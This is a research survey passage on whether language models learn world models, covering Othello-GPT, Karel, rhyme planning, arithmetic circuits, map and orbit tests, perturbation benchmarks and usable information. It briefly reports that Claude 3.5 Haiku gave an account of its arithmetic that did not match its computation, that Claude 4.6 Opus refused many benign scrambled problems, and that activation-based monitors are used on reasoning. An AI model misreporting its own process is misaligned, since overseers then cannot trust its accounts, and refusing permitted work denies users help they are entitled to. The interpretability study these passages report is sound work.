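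### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on a network they had trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Telling whether a move is legal therefore requires knowing the discs' current colours, which can change several times in a game.

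The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Its training data were lists of moves, with no board, colours or rules. The researchers trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. In new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the copy trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the championship copy and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

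Memorisation can't explain this result. The researchers trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across layers, in per cent.

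| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The untrained network is the important comparison because its activations also preserve some information about the moves. If the nonlinear probe had been computing the board position on its own, it should have done much better than the linear probe on the untrained network too.

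The linear probes did poorly partly because of how the researchers had labelled the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg studied the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, they found a linear representation of the board.

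To intervene, Li and colleagues picked one square in a position and adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers otherwise used unedited information from earlier ones. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone.

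The test also included 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, where the model averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. Memorized move sequences could hardly explain this result, since no legal sequence leads to those positions.

The same technique can show which squares a prediction depends on. The researchers edited one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as would be expected if it had learned something about strategy.

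The result appears in more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models.

Othello suits the world-model view unusually well. The moves determine the board exactly, so there is no uncertainty to track, and the legal moves depend on little besides the board. Most text comes from processes more complicated than a game with 64 squares and a page of rules.

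### Programs for a robot

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) studied a subject closer to language, the meaning of computer programs. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid with obstacles. Their programs used five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

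The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each program followed five pairs of 8-by-8 grids that showed the world before and after the program ran. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict this text. Given five new pairs of grids, the model wrote a program that turned every starting grid into its final grid 92.4 per cent of the time. The training text contained no grids from partway through a program.

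As the model wrote each command, probes nevertheless estimated, with some success, the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. By the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2 per cent on a combined measure of the three, and a two-layer network scored 82.3 per cent. In the second half of training, these scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

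One objection to this experiment is that the activations might hold only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might learn to run them. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations the same but changed what the commands meant. In one version, they swapped left and right. In another, they changed the meaning of every command, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. They ran the old programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict where the robot would now be. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn any of these meanings equally well.

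| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All the probes did worse with the altered meanings. The activations therefore hold more than a list of commands, and what they hold fits the real meanings better. But the loss for the two-layer network was modest, which suggests that a strong probe can do much of the work itself. (The small loss from swapping left and right is less telling, since it mostly just mirrors the robot's path.)

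Jin and Rinard also found signs that the model represents commands it has yet to write. Their two-layer probe scored 77.3 when predicting the robot's situation two commands ahead. Someone who knew the current situation perfectly and assumed it would stay the same would score 75.6. One command ahead, however, the probe scored 79.2, below this baseline's 83.9. Jin and Rinard give more weight to the baseline's score declining faster than the probe's.

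Bender and Koller had accepted that a system might learn meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers had given it the ability to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's model was not given this ability. Their experiment doesn't fully answer the octopus argument, however, because the training text includes the grids that give these programs their meaning. Although they call their control an intervention, they changed the meanings of the commands rather than the model's activations, so they did not test whether the model uses its representation of the robot to write programs.

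### Planning a rhyme

Othello-GPT and the Karel model were small networks with one narrow task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network. It had 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They used the substitute to trace which features led to a given output, then tested the explanation by changing those features in the original model.

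In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct path. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the rhyming sound had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

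These features affected the whole line. They helped to produce the word "like", which leads naturally to "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a different lead-in, one that suited "habit". When they suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" from another poem, the model became more likely to end the line with "green". The edit worked only at the line break.

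In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. It usually changed the rest of the line to lead up to that word. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model had originally written about "the peaceful night", but with the "green" feature active it wrote about a meadow. Some results were awkward, such as a line about trying "to be helpful and green" in a limerick about a bot named Claude.

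So at least some of the coherence in the model's verse comes from choosing a word in advance and writing towards it. A table of n-grams has no representation of a word it has yet to reach. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the planning. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from the successes.

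### Unspoken steps in newer models

Anthropic's researchers applied a different technique to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For every layer and every token in the vocabulary, their Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the model's chance of producing that token, immediately or later. They average this effect over a thousand texts to get a direction in the activations for each token. They can use these directions to list the concepts active at a given moment or to replace one concept with another.

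In one experiment, the model was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens picked up "nine" at one depth in the network and "seven" at a later one. In the last few layers it picked up only the rest of "crookedly", and neither number appeared in the output.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens picked up "Soccer" just before the model answered, and when they swapped it for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They repeated such swaps for many concepts, splitting the model's representation of each into the part the lens captures and the rest. The lens part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in the representation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per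 cent when they swapped the rest.

The paper also reports that when the researchers suppress the representations that the lens captures, the model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences but struggles with more complex reasoning. Fluency and complex reasoning seem to rely partly on different mechanisms. If so, polished prose is poor evidence that a model has reasoned about its subject, much as defenders of the statistical view have argued.

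Anthropic invited outside commentaries on the paper. The collection, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes a replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the lens finds something significant but warns that "it's easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis" of such results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe preliminary work in *Circuits Updates* on a revised version of the lens that discards noisy data and identifies intermediate reasoning steps more reliably.

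### What counts as a world model

Three of the researchers behind Othello-GPT later tried to pin the term down. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start with a world whose state is w and a process of observation, α, that turns it into input for a network. The network's early layers, f, turn the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g reads from them what a simple description of the world, φ, would give:

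g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

In Othello, w is a game in progress, α(w) is its list of moves, g is the probe and φ(w) is the position on the board. In practice, the two sides need only match approximately. Both g and φ must be simple, because otherwise g could compute φ(w) itself, and almost any network would qualify as having an internal model.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if an equally simple function couldn't get the same information straight from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of relationships such as those between countries and their capitals, so finding such a map in a language model doesn't show that the network learned it. A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function can recover it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative will represent their sentiment, but this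 isn't emergent because the label already gives the sentiment. A world model is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, which researchers can test by editing the world model and checking whether the output changes.

The table applies these conditions to the cases above. Entries marked "probably" are based on what the input or output contains, or on indirect evidence, because nobody ran the exact test.

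| Case | Learned | Emergent | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the three-letter source | Probably, as the fit improves with training | No, the next-letter probabilities nearly give them away | Untested |
| Beliefs about the two-random-digits source | Probably, for the same reason | Yes | Untested |
| The board in Othello-GPT | Yes, the same probes fail on an untrained network | Probably, as legal moves alone don't fix the board | Yes |
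| The robot's situation in Karel | Partly, as altered meanings are harder to read | Probably, as the next command doesn't give its position | Untested |
| Texas in the Dallas question | Doubtful, as "Dallas" points to it | Doubtful, as "Austin" points to it | Yes |

Othello-GPT fits the criteria best, as one might expect, since the same researchers proposed them. The rhyme plan doesn't fit them, because it represents words the model has yet to write, not a state of the world underlying the words it has read. It is still an internal representation, and it has been shown to affect the text.

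Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately set a low standard for what counts as a world model. A network meets it by representing the current state of its subject, even if it doesn't represent the rules by which that state changes. Perfect predictions are not necessary, and they are not sufficient either, since a lookup table could follow a game of noughts and crosses without a model of it. A fuller world model must also work in new situations, and some apparent world models fail tests of this. Even Othello-GPT relies on brittle heuristics as well as its representation of the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that researchers will find at most local world models in general-purpose systems, which operate in some contexts but not others.

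### How far complete accounts have got

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how these combine to produce behaviour. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that a complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. The team has had more success translating activations into text. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. One reason Lindsey gives for urgency, which also bears on the world-model view, is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of that reasoning can now be examined only with these tools.

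Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) illustrates how hard full reverse-engineering is. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center train tiny networks on algorithmic tasks and try to understand them completely. As of January 2026, the largest network they believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

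Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. On this account, neurons in early image models looked incoherent mainly because of fixable problems with the models' architecture and weak tools for studying them. But even a correct label for every neuron wouldn't show how much of a thousand-word essay depends on a representation of its subject and how much on simpler patterns.

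## The view that competence comes from many partial patterns

The third view is that a language model has real internal structure, but much of it consists of overlapping rules of limited range. On inputs the rules don't cover, the model fails in ways that seem odd for something so capable. Othello-GPT fits this description because it has brittle heuristics alongside a representation of the board. Arithmetic is a good test of this view because one general method works for every sum and anyone can check the answers.

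### Arithmetic from overlapping rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) whether language models calculate with a general method or recall memorised answers. They studied four models with public weights, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the answer in one step.

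To find the parts that matter, they ran a prompt through the model but replaced one component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured how far the probabilities shifted from the first prompt's answer to the second's. A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copied the two numbers and the operator to the final position. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, could account for most of the model's arithmetic.

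The researchers plotted each important neuron's activity for pairs of numbers up to 300. Some neurons respond when the answer falls in a range, such as 150 to 180. Others respond to a remainder (for example, when the first number is even), to a digit in a certain place, or to two identical numbers. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such rule. It accepted a match if the rule covered just over 60 per cent of the prompts it should, so many of the labels are approximate.

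One example is 42 + 212 = 254. One neuron late in the network responds to answers between about 240 and 270, and to answers with a 5 in the tens place. It most strongly favours the ten numbers from 250 to 259, so it can't single out 254. An earlier neuron responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as 42 and 212 both do. These remainders add up to 4, so a later neuron could favour answers with a remainder of 4. The table shows a simplified version with invented scores, in which each rule adds 3 to the raw score of every answer it fits. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the total scores, as in sampling at a temperature of 1.

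| Rule | 244 | 253 | 254 | 255 | 264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer between 240 and 270 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 in the tens place | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Remainder of 4 when divided by 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

No single rule identifies 254, but together the rules make it clearly the most likely answer. Without the remainder rule, its probability would drop to 0.32, the same as for 253 and 255.

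Nikankin and colleagues did something similar with the real model. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, and by less on other prompts. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than sums it got right, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain its mistakes. However, the neurons matching the sums it got wrong gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

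### A calculator made of parts

Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together, these give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match its computation.

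These paths resemble the rules in Llama, since one narrows the range and the other determines the last digit. But combining a correct last digit with an estimate that is off by less than 5 always gives the right answer. Rules of limited scope can therefore form a general method if they combine reliably.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found such a method in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts the result to February. It uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

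*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company Goodfire's account of its own research, explains the addition step. The model represents a number by its position on several circles, each of which records the remainder after division by a particular number. For example, 17 is at 1 on the circle for 2, at 2 on the circle for 5, at 7 on the circle for 10 and at 17 on the circle for 100. When the model adds 6 and 8, separate groups of neurons compute in parallel that the sum's remainder is 0 for 2, 4 for 5 and 4 for 10. The largest circle places 14 very close to 13 and 15, and the smaller ones may help to tell them apart. When the researchers changed the positions on the circles, the model named a different month. However, they had to make the signals many times stronger than normal, and they call their account incomplete.

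This mechanism would look much like a collection of remainder rules if viewed one neuron at a time, so the two studies may partly describe the same thing. Nikankin and colleagues think circular features are only part of it. According to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), exact computation and heuristics may coexist in one model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general circuit is a reason to trust a model on new sums, as long as the model keeps using it. People who hold the partial-pattern view can accept that such circuits exist, but they doubt that models use them consistently.

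### A street map that doesn't fit together

A model built from partial rules could make nearly perfect predictions that don't add up to a coherent picture. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised tests for this. They describe the world as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. In their main example, a state is an intersection in Manhattan together with a destination, and a move is valid if a street leads in that direction. Let L(q) be the set of all move sequences that are valid from state q. Let Lₘ(s) be the set of continuations the model accepts after a sequence s, meaning that it gives every token in them a probability above 1 per cent. The model has recovered the map if

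Lₘ(s) = L(q)

for every state q and every sequence s that leads to it. This is true exactly when the model accepts all valid next tokens, and no others, at every step.

Being almost right at every step is much weaker evidence. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

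Longer sequences reveal the program's lack of information about the board. Suppose the first column has three free places on one board and five on another. Three more discs there are legal on both boards, but a fourth is legal only on the second. The researchers' distinction test uses minimal sequences like these four moves, which are valid from one state but not the other. Recall is the share of these sequences that the model also accepts from only the correct state. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing sequences that actually distinguish the states. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both.

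The researchers trained transformers on directions for trips between Manhattan intersections, using shortest routes, shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, or random walks. All three models chose a legal next turn almost every time, and linear probes could identify the current intersection from their activations more than 90 per cent of the time. They then added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the results in per cent.

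| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 35 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 5 | 37 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 50 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The researchers also drew the street map implied by each model's routes. Even the map from the random-walk model had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the model's map.

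The first two models may have low recall partly because the test counts it as an error when a model gives a very low probability to a legal turn. A model trained on shortest routes should do this when the turn leads away from the destination. This doesn't explain the detour results as well, because a driver with a correct map could plan a new route. But the random-walk model handled detours well, which suggests that the coherence of a model's map depends heavily on the variety of its training data.

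### Good orbits and the wrong force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

Their test measures inductive bias, which is how a learner tends to generalise from a small amount of data. They fine-tuned copies of the model on many small datasets whose outputs depended only on the true state of the solar system, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Write φ(x) for the state behind an input x, and m_D for the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. In the simplest version of the test, a model that has learned the states should satisfy

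φ(x) = φ(x′) ⇒ m_D(x) = m_D(x′)

for every dataset, and it should usually give different outputs for inputs in different states. The orbit test used a continuous version of this. The model often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of gravity, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

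for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance had no effect. A simple method that was given the true states recovered Newton's law from every sample.

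A model can predict orbits without this law because the shape and timing of an ellipse are enough. Johannes Kepler used them to predict planetary motion before Isaac Newton explained it. A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the mass is almost impossible to infer from the planet's positions. The researchers allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data.

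They also ran a small test on three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten of its force values, without being told what the values measured, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although such models are trained on plenty of text about physics.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) shows that transformers can learn Newton's account of orbits. The researchers built in three general assumptions, including that nearby positions are related and that the recent past matters most. The model learned to use forces when its context was short, but fitted the geometry of the whole orbit, as Kepler did, when its context was long. More context can therefore make it easier to predict well without learning the underlying law.

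### Is pattern matching shallow?

In these tests, a patchwork of rules counts as a poor substitute for a proper model of the world. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, argue that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence and not an alternative to it. Language models' ability to make sense of passages full of invented words prompted their argument.

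Their argument draws on construction grammar, the theory that knowing a language means knowing many patterns, from very specific to very general. "Kick the bucket" is a fixed phrase. "Jog ___ memory" has a slot that takes "her" or "Bill's" but not "envelope's". The template of a subject, a verb and two objects is more general still, and covers both "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "He baked her a muffin". One template leaves most of the meaning open, but several together narrow it down, much as the arithmetic rules narrow down an answer.

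Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also point out that people reason less like calculators than they think they do. Nearly all the adults they have tested can define an even number, yet people often mistake 798 for an odd one. When asked to pick out triangles, many also leave out those with three unequal sides. In their view, people manage rigorous mathematics by extending their pattern matching with tools such as notation, diagrams and language.

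If this is right, finding a patchwork of rules in a model doesn't show that the model lacks intelligence. But it doesn't settle the dispute about what models can do. Once "pattern" covers both a fixed idiom and a template with four open slots, saying that a model matches patterns no longer predicts its mistakes. How abstract the patterns are and whether the model combines them consistently matter more. Researchers can test abstraction by changing details of a problem that shouldn't affect its solution method.

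### Changing the details of a problem

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made this kind of test well known by turning school mathematics problems into templates. In one template, a cook peels shrimps at a certain rate and then fries them in batches. The names, food and numbers vary, but the method stays the same. If the cook peels 5 shrimps a minute and fries each batch of 20 for 6 minutes, 100 shrimps take 100/5 + (100/20) × 6 = 50 minutes. The best-known result was that adding one irrelevant clause to a problem could reduce accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

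More recent models do much better when only the names and numbers change. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and the templates typically lowered their scores by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Rewriting the story while keeping the calculation, for example by replacing a spreading plague with a spreading rumour, lowered scores by about 3 to 7 points, and doing both lowered them by about 7 to 11. These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary rewrite, because the researchers filtered out many of the variants on which three other models performed alike.

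In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of harder competition problems, for instance by reversing the word order, and told the models how to decode it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped, while Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts. Models with public weights lost up to 54 per cent of their accuracy on average.

Irrelevant details can still reduce accuracy. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), an irrelevant clause written as a natural part of the story reduced accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points. Filler containing a number reduced it by 5 to 7 points, and filler without one had no measurable effect, so extra length was not the problem. One would expect these results from a rule such as "use every number in the question", which works for most school problems.

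Random changes can also miss a model's weak spots. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searched the templates for the variants on which each model did worst, using older open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Performance dropped up to five times more on these variants than on random ones. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that the stronger ones handled paraphrases, typing errors and layout changes well. But all four did badly on problems with an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem with the premise.

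Strong models do only slightly worse when the names and numbers in a problem are changed, which counts against the idea that they depend on familiar wording. These small losses don't show whether a model represents the situation in the problem or has a large stock of abstract rules. Failures concentrated on certain kinds of problems, such as those with impossible premises, fit a stock of rules better, but most of these results come from models that are no longer the best available.

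### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about several of the measurements that follow.

| Measurement | Shallow statistics | Internal model of the subject | Many partial patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding more context | Little gain beyond nearby text, and the order of distant words hardly matters | Gains wherever earlier text bears on the subject | Gains for some kinds of information but not others |
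| Removing most of the content words | The meaning goes with the familiar word sequences | The model recovers whatever the remaining clues determine | The model recovers the structure and type of text but invents many details |
| Reducing model size or training | Fluency survives, with little coherence over long passages | Coherence depends on having enough capacity to track the subject | Coherence survives in narrow kinds of text first |
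| Giving a few bits of help with a hard problem | Rarely enough, as the model can't reason from the hint | Often enough, if the model can work out the consequences | Enough for some types of problem but not others |

The number of bits in a generated text, and how much the text reveals about its prompt or the model that produced it, are less useful for telling the views apart. Both depend on the probabilities a model assigns, and different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities.

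The partial-pattern view explains mixed results most easily, because it predicts them. To be useful, it must also predict where a model will fail. The taxi experiment suggests one such prediction, which is that failures should be most common in situations the training data rarely covered.

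## How much of its context a model uses

Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, accepts a context of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, but it may not need most of them. Researchers measure how much a model gains from earlier text by hiding or scrambling part of it and seeing how much worse the predictions become. They first have to decide what kind of information to count, because a text can contain clues that no real predictor could use.

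### Usable information

In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) give the example of a document that contains a user's hashed password, "ave$@To9!", and later continues with "The user's password is". Hashing scrambles a password with a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. In Shannon's terms the hash is very informative, because only a few passwords produce it, and a predictor with unlimited time could hash every possible password until one matched. But the hash doesn't help a language model predict the password. O'Connor and Andreas ask whether the difference between "A dog bit a man" and "A man bit a dog" at the start of a news article might be equally inaccessible to a model.

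To leave out clues of this kind, they measure usable information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined relative to a class of predictors V, such as all networks of a certain design. Let Hᵥ(Y) be the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in the class can achieve on Y without seeing X, and Hᵥ(Y|X) the lowest that any can achieve with X. The usable information is the difference:

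Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y|X)

Usable information equals mutual information if V, the class of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor. Mutual information is the same in both directions, but with a narrower class, usable information can differ by direction. For example, a predictor may be able to compute a hash from a password but not recover the password from the hash. Processing a message can never increase its mutual information with anything else, but decrypting an intercepted message makes it more useful to the reader, which Xu and colleagues count as an increase in usable information.

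Usable information is never negative if the predictors in the class can ignore X, but the value for a single case can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the pointwise version, which compares the surprisal of one outcome with and without one input. This is the calculation in the kettle example, with both surprisals coming from the best predictors in the class.

### Scrambling at test time and retraining

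*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) tested how changing the context of a trained LSTM affected its predictions. An LSTM is a kind of recurrent network that was common before transformers. Giving the model more than about 200 tokens of context hardly improved its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. The model needed no more than 50 tokens to predict frequent words, but having more than 200 helped it predict rare ones.

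Khandelwal and colleagues found that an LSTM language model used the order of words over a shorter range than the words themselves. When they shuffled all the words more than 50 tokens back, the model's predictions were as good as before, but replacing those words with a random passage made the predictions worse. They concluded that the LSTM remembers the distant past only as "a rough semantic field or topic".

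They acknowledged a weakness in their method. The LSTM had never seen scrambled text in training, so its predictions could get worse either because scrambling removed something useful or because the input was unfamiliar. They therefore treated the losses they measured as upper bounds.

O'Connor and Andreas avoid this problem by training a new model for each alteration. If a model has only ever seen distant text with the verbs removed, missing verbs can't surprise it, and any remaining loss comes from the missing information. They compare three models: one that never sees the distant text, one that sees it intact and one that sees only an altered (or ablated) version. With each model's average surprisal on new text as its loss, they define

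ablated information = (loss with altered text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the text − loss with intact text)

Suppose a model averages 4.00 bits per token without the distant text, 3.94 with the intact text, and 3.96 with an altered version. The intact text lowers the average by 0.06 bits per token, and the alteration undoes 0.02 of that reduction. The ablated information is 0.02/0.06, or 33 per cent. A score of 0 means the alteration removed nothing the model could use, and a score of 100 per cent means the altered text helps no more than having no distant text.

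The two methods can give very different results. O'Connor and Andreas repeated several of their tests by altering text only at test time. Deleting whole classes of words then made predictions much worse, including in cases where the retrained models had lost no usable information.

Retraining, however, shows only what a model of this kind could extract from the altered text, not what the original model relies on. A model trained on text without verbs may learn to guess them from the nouns, while the original model could still be using the verbs whenever they are there. Usable information is therefore a better guide to what the text offers than to what one particular network uses.

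### What a small transformer gets from distant text

For their main experiment, O'Connor and Andreas trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of English Wikipedia. They altered a stretch of 512 tokens and left the text after it intact. In the mid-range condition, they scored predictions of the first 256 tokens after the altered stretch. In the long-range condition, they scored predictions of the next 256, so at least 256 intact tokens separated the altered text from each predicted token. The table gives the percentage of usable information that each alteration removed.

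| Alteration to the 512 tokens | Mid range | Long range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41 | 84 |
| Cut into three-word blocks and shuffle the blocks | 31 | 50 |
| Shuffle the three-word blocks within each sentence | 16 | 35 |
| Shuffle the words within each three-word block | 14 | 41 |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17 | 14 |
| Replace with the 512 tokens that came before | 55 | 69 |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39 | 31 |
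| Keep only nouns | 20 | Less than 0 |

Shuffling all the words in distant text removed most of its usable information, so transformers, at least, do not treat that text as an unordered bag of words. Changing the order of whole sentences had much less effect, but shuffling the words within each sentence removed 55 per cent of the usable information.

In the abstract, O'Connor and Andreas write that shuffling words within sentences and deleting everything except nouns each remove "less than 15%" of the usable information at both ranges. Their detailed results don't support this. Shuffling within sentences removed 55 per cent, and keeping only nouns removed 20 per cent at mid range.

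The value of distant text also depends on something specific to the passage, beyond its topic. Replacing the altered stretch with the 512 tokens before it removed 55 per cent of the information at mid range and 69 per cent at long range, even though those tokens come from the same article and usually concern the same subject.

Models may be using names and phrases that recur in the text. If a passage mentions Elsevier N.V., a model that later meets "Elsevier" can predict "N.V." by finding the earlier pair, but only if the two words are still next to each other. Shuffling the words separates such pairs. Keeping only the nouns preserves them, which could help explain why deleting so much text did so little harm. But names can't be the full explanation, because a context of only names and quantities lost about a third of the information.

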